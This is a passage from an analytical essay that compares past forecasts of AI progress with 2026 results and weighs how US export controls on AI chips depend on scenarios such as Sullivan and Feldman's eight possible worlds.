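The officials made almost no forecasts that anyone can score. In 2021 and 2022, they gave no dates for AGI. Buchanan's forecast runs to the end of the decade and Chhabra's to September 2028, so neither has failed yet. Sullivan called powerful AI a "distinct possibility" within a couple of years, which no outcome could prove wrong. But one can check whether people who expected rapid progress have generally been more accurate than people who expected less.

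In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026), the writer Benjamin Todd compared forecasts of AI progress with 18 months of results, up to October 2026. Superforecasters, people with the best records at predicting world events, underestimated progress the most, along with the general public. AI experts also underestimated it, but by less. Company leaders were mostly a little too optimistic. Todd's rule of thumb is that what they promised within six months took six to 18 months.

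| What people forecast | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath score by the end of 2026 | 32% (Todd, who was more optimistic than most) | 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, by the end of 2026 | 23% (Todd, again well above average) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of tasks AI completes 80% of the time, by the end of 2026 | 3 hours (most forecasters) | Reached in April 2026 |
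| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic by the end of 2026 | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI help by the end of 2025 | 4% (most forecasters) | 5.7% |

Forecasts about mathematics were the furthest off. In a December 2024 survey of more than a thousand published AI researchers, the median forecast for when AI would solve a famous open mathematics problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, was about 2054. In September 2026, OpenAI published an AI solution to the Millennium problem on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. Todd had given such a result only a 7% chance by the end of 2027. Eric Schmidt, the former chairman of the NSCAI, was among the few who expected it. Marcus had called Schmidt's July 2025 prediction "pure fantasy".

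The critics' own expectations have been less accurate. Farrell wrote in January 2025 that he was very confident the world was not on the verge of an epochal change, though he added that he was no oracle. He also quoted Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who advised giving less weight to AI companies' forecasts because the companies have a commercial interest in them. Despite that interest, those forecasts turned out to be closer than most over the next two years. MacCarthy's judgment in February 2026 that progress had plateaued was out of date within months.

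Even *AI 2027*, which many readers considered extreme, has not been far off. Todd reports that events have moved at 70% to 90% of the scenario's speed. At that rate, an event it placed 30 months after publication would take 33 to 43 months. The scenario was also faster than its authors' median forecasts for AGI, which Kokotajlo and Lifland say ranged from 2028 to 2035.

Todd's scoring has limits. He had argued in March 2025 that there was a significant chance of AGI by 2030, so the result supports his existing view, although he is open about what he got wrong. The measures also aren't independent, because a single acceleration in AI progress after 2024 would raise most of them. Most forecasters, including Todd, were right that AI would not have large effects on economic output or employment by now, so the sceptics have arguably done reasonably well on those effects.

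This evidence shows that AI's abilities grew faster than expected, though not that AGI will arrive by any particular date. It counts against the charge that people with short timelines were obviously carried away. In 2021, a group of competitive forecasters underestimated how fast models would improve on MMLU, a benchmark of exam-like questions, and most forecasters were still underestimating AI progress in 2025. If the officials gave rapid progress more weight than other people in Washington did, they have so far been more accurate.

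Officials may have been right to take short timelines seriously, but partly for the wrong reason. Much of the progress since 2024 came from reasoning models, which got better results without the steady growth in training runs that officials would have expected from the original scaling laws.

### Fast progress and lasting leads

Suppose two countries' AI improves at the same rate and one is six months ahead. If AI ability had a single measure that doubled every six months, the leader would always score twice as high. If it doubled every month, the leader would score 64 times as high. Faster progress makes a six-month lead more valuable while it lasts, but the follower still reaches any given level six months later. The lead becomes permanent only if the gap in time keeps growing, or if the leader uses those six months to do something the follower can't undo.

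*Modeling the geopolitics of AI development* argues that once AI has automated most of the main bottlenecks in AI research, the best AI may also produce the fastest improvements, and the leader's advantage can then only grow. This holds if the United States and China develop their AI separately, but distillation currently lets Chinese developers share in American progress.

Mallaby's objection is about how long it takes to put AI to use once the research is done. He gave the Council on Foreign Relations audience the example of a law firm. Before the firm can use a new model, its clients have to agree to let AI handle their data, someone has to make sure hackers can't get at it, and everyone has to sign complicated agreements. A model that can improve its own code doesn't make these steps happen overnight. Armies have similar problems, with more secrecy and higher stakes. A sufficiently capable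 AI might find ways around some of these delays, so the objection applies less strongly to true superintelligence than to the AI of 2026.

A rival may also attack rather than accept losing. Schneider raised this with Buchanan on ChinaTalk, asking what happens to a country with ten times as many data centres if the power goes out or drones fly into them. Buchanan replied that he would never advise a nation to stake its whole future on superintelligence, though he considered leadership in AI very important.

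The United States was the only country with nuclear weapons for four years after 1945, and it did not stop the Soviet Union from building its own. Although an atom bomb doesn't help to design the next one, as believers in an intelligence explosion can point out, the example shows that a country can have a powerful weapon first without being willing and able to use that advantage to keep others from getting it.

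The year 2026 was a partial test because AI improved very quickly and Chinese developers stayed close. Estimates of the American lead were three to six months in the spring and about the same in October. According to AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire* (2026), the testing company Artificial Analysis gave Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro a score of 55 that month, ahead of GPT-6 Astra at 53 and behind only Claude Opus 5.5. Moonshot promised to let anyone download the model by November 4. These results show that very fast progress need not widen the lead, but they don't disprove the theory of a runaway leader, because one combined score can hide large differences and AI had not yet taken over most AI research.

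The value of 10 in the calculation assumed that a lead would be decisive. If there is only a one in five chance that it would be, and a lead is otherwise worth nothing extra, the value falls to 2. The chance of powerful AI needed to justify the policy then rises from 5% to 25% in the second row of the first table, and from 25% to an impossible 125% in the third. An official could therefore be right about when powerful AI will arrive and still be wrong to support the more expensive policy.

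### Eight possible worlds

Sullivan has since proposed a way to make such assumptions explicit. He and Tal Feldman, who had built AI systems in the government, described eight possible worlds in a January 2026 *Foreign Affairs* essay (reprinted in Kritik Bakis' *Geopolitics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). The worlds come from combining two possible answers to each of three questions. The first is whether AI will reach superintelligence or remain "bounded and jagged", meaning very good at some tasks and poor at others, with progress eventually hitting limits for a while. The second is whether breakthroughs are hard or easy to copy. The third is whether China is racing to build the best models or concentrating on using existing ones.

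| World | AI progress | Catching up | Is China racing? | What the essay recommends on chips or access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Superintelligence | Hard | Yes | Tighten export controls as far as the government can enforce them |
| 2 | Superintelligence | Hard | No | Protect compute and model weights; share access selectively with allies |
| 3 | Superintelligence | Easy | Yes | Keep controls to buy time, unless China has good chips of its own |
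| 4 | Superintelligence | Easy | No | Use a brief lead to strengthen defences or block others; spread safe systems abroad |
| 5 | Bounded | Hard | Yes | Keep controls to slow China, without hindering American sales abroad |
| 6 | Bounded | Hard | No | Welcome partners, but keep the critical parts at home |
| 7 | Bounded | Easy | Yes | Expect less from controls, which could even backfire; spread American systems |
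| 8 | Bounded | Easy | No | Make American and allied systems the world's default |

MacCarthy cites this essay to support his view that decisions about chip controls depend largely on whether superintelligence is near. The essay's scenarios only partly support that view, because how easily China can copy a breakthrough matters about as much as how powerful AI becomes. Export controls remain valuable in World 5, where superintelligence never arrives but catching up is hard, and are less useful in World 3, where superintelligence arrives but catching up is easy.

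The reason copying is easy also matters. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) attributes DeepSeek's success to better memory management and training on synthetic (computer-generated) data. Such advances let a country do more with few chips, but more chips would still help. Sullivan and Feldman say that controls can buy time in this case and become essentially useless only if China develops a good alternative supply of computing power. China was still short of chips in 2026, so their framework supports keeping controls even though Chinese models were close behind. The framework gives weaker support to Sullivan's reaction to the H200 sales, which he called "nuts" and described as handing away the American advantage. That much alarm fits World 1 or World 5 better than a world in which China catches up within months.

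Sullivan and Feldman recommend that policymakers choose the world they think most likely, test each policy against it, and then check how much damage the policy would do in the others. They favour policies that work in several worlds or that a government can reverse. Intelligence agencies would watch for signs that one world was becoming more likely. This is a much better way to treat short timelines than assuming or dismissing them. But the essay appeared a year after Sullivan left office, so it isn't evidence of how his staff made decisions in 2022. In his October 2024 speech, he prepared for a range of outcomes without choosing one, which suggests that he was already thinking this way by then.

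The essay gives no probabilities. If someone treated each of the three questions as a coin toss, World 1 would have a 12.5% chance. Worlds 1 and 2, where superintelligence arrives and a lead is hard to overcome, would have a combined chance of 25%. That is well above the 5% needed to justify the cheaper policy in the first table, and equal to the break-even point for the more expensive one.

It also leaves out dates, which is a serious omission because the controls become less effective over time. Superintelligence in 2029 or in 2045 would belong to World 1, where the advice is to tighten controls as far as possible. China will probably still be short of advanced chips in 2029, but by 2045 it may have been making its own for a decade, and the controls would have given Chinese companies a reason to start.
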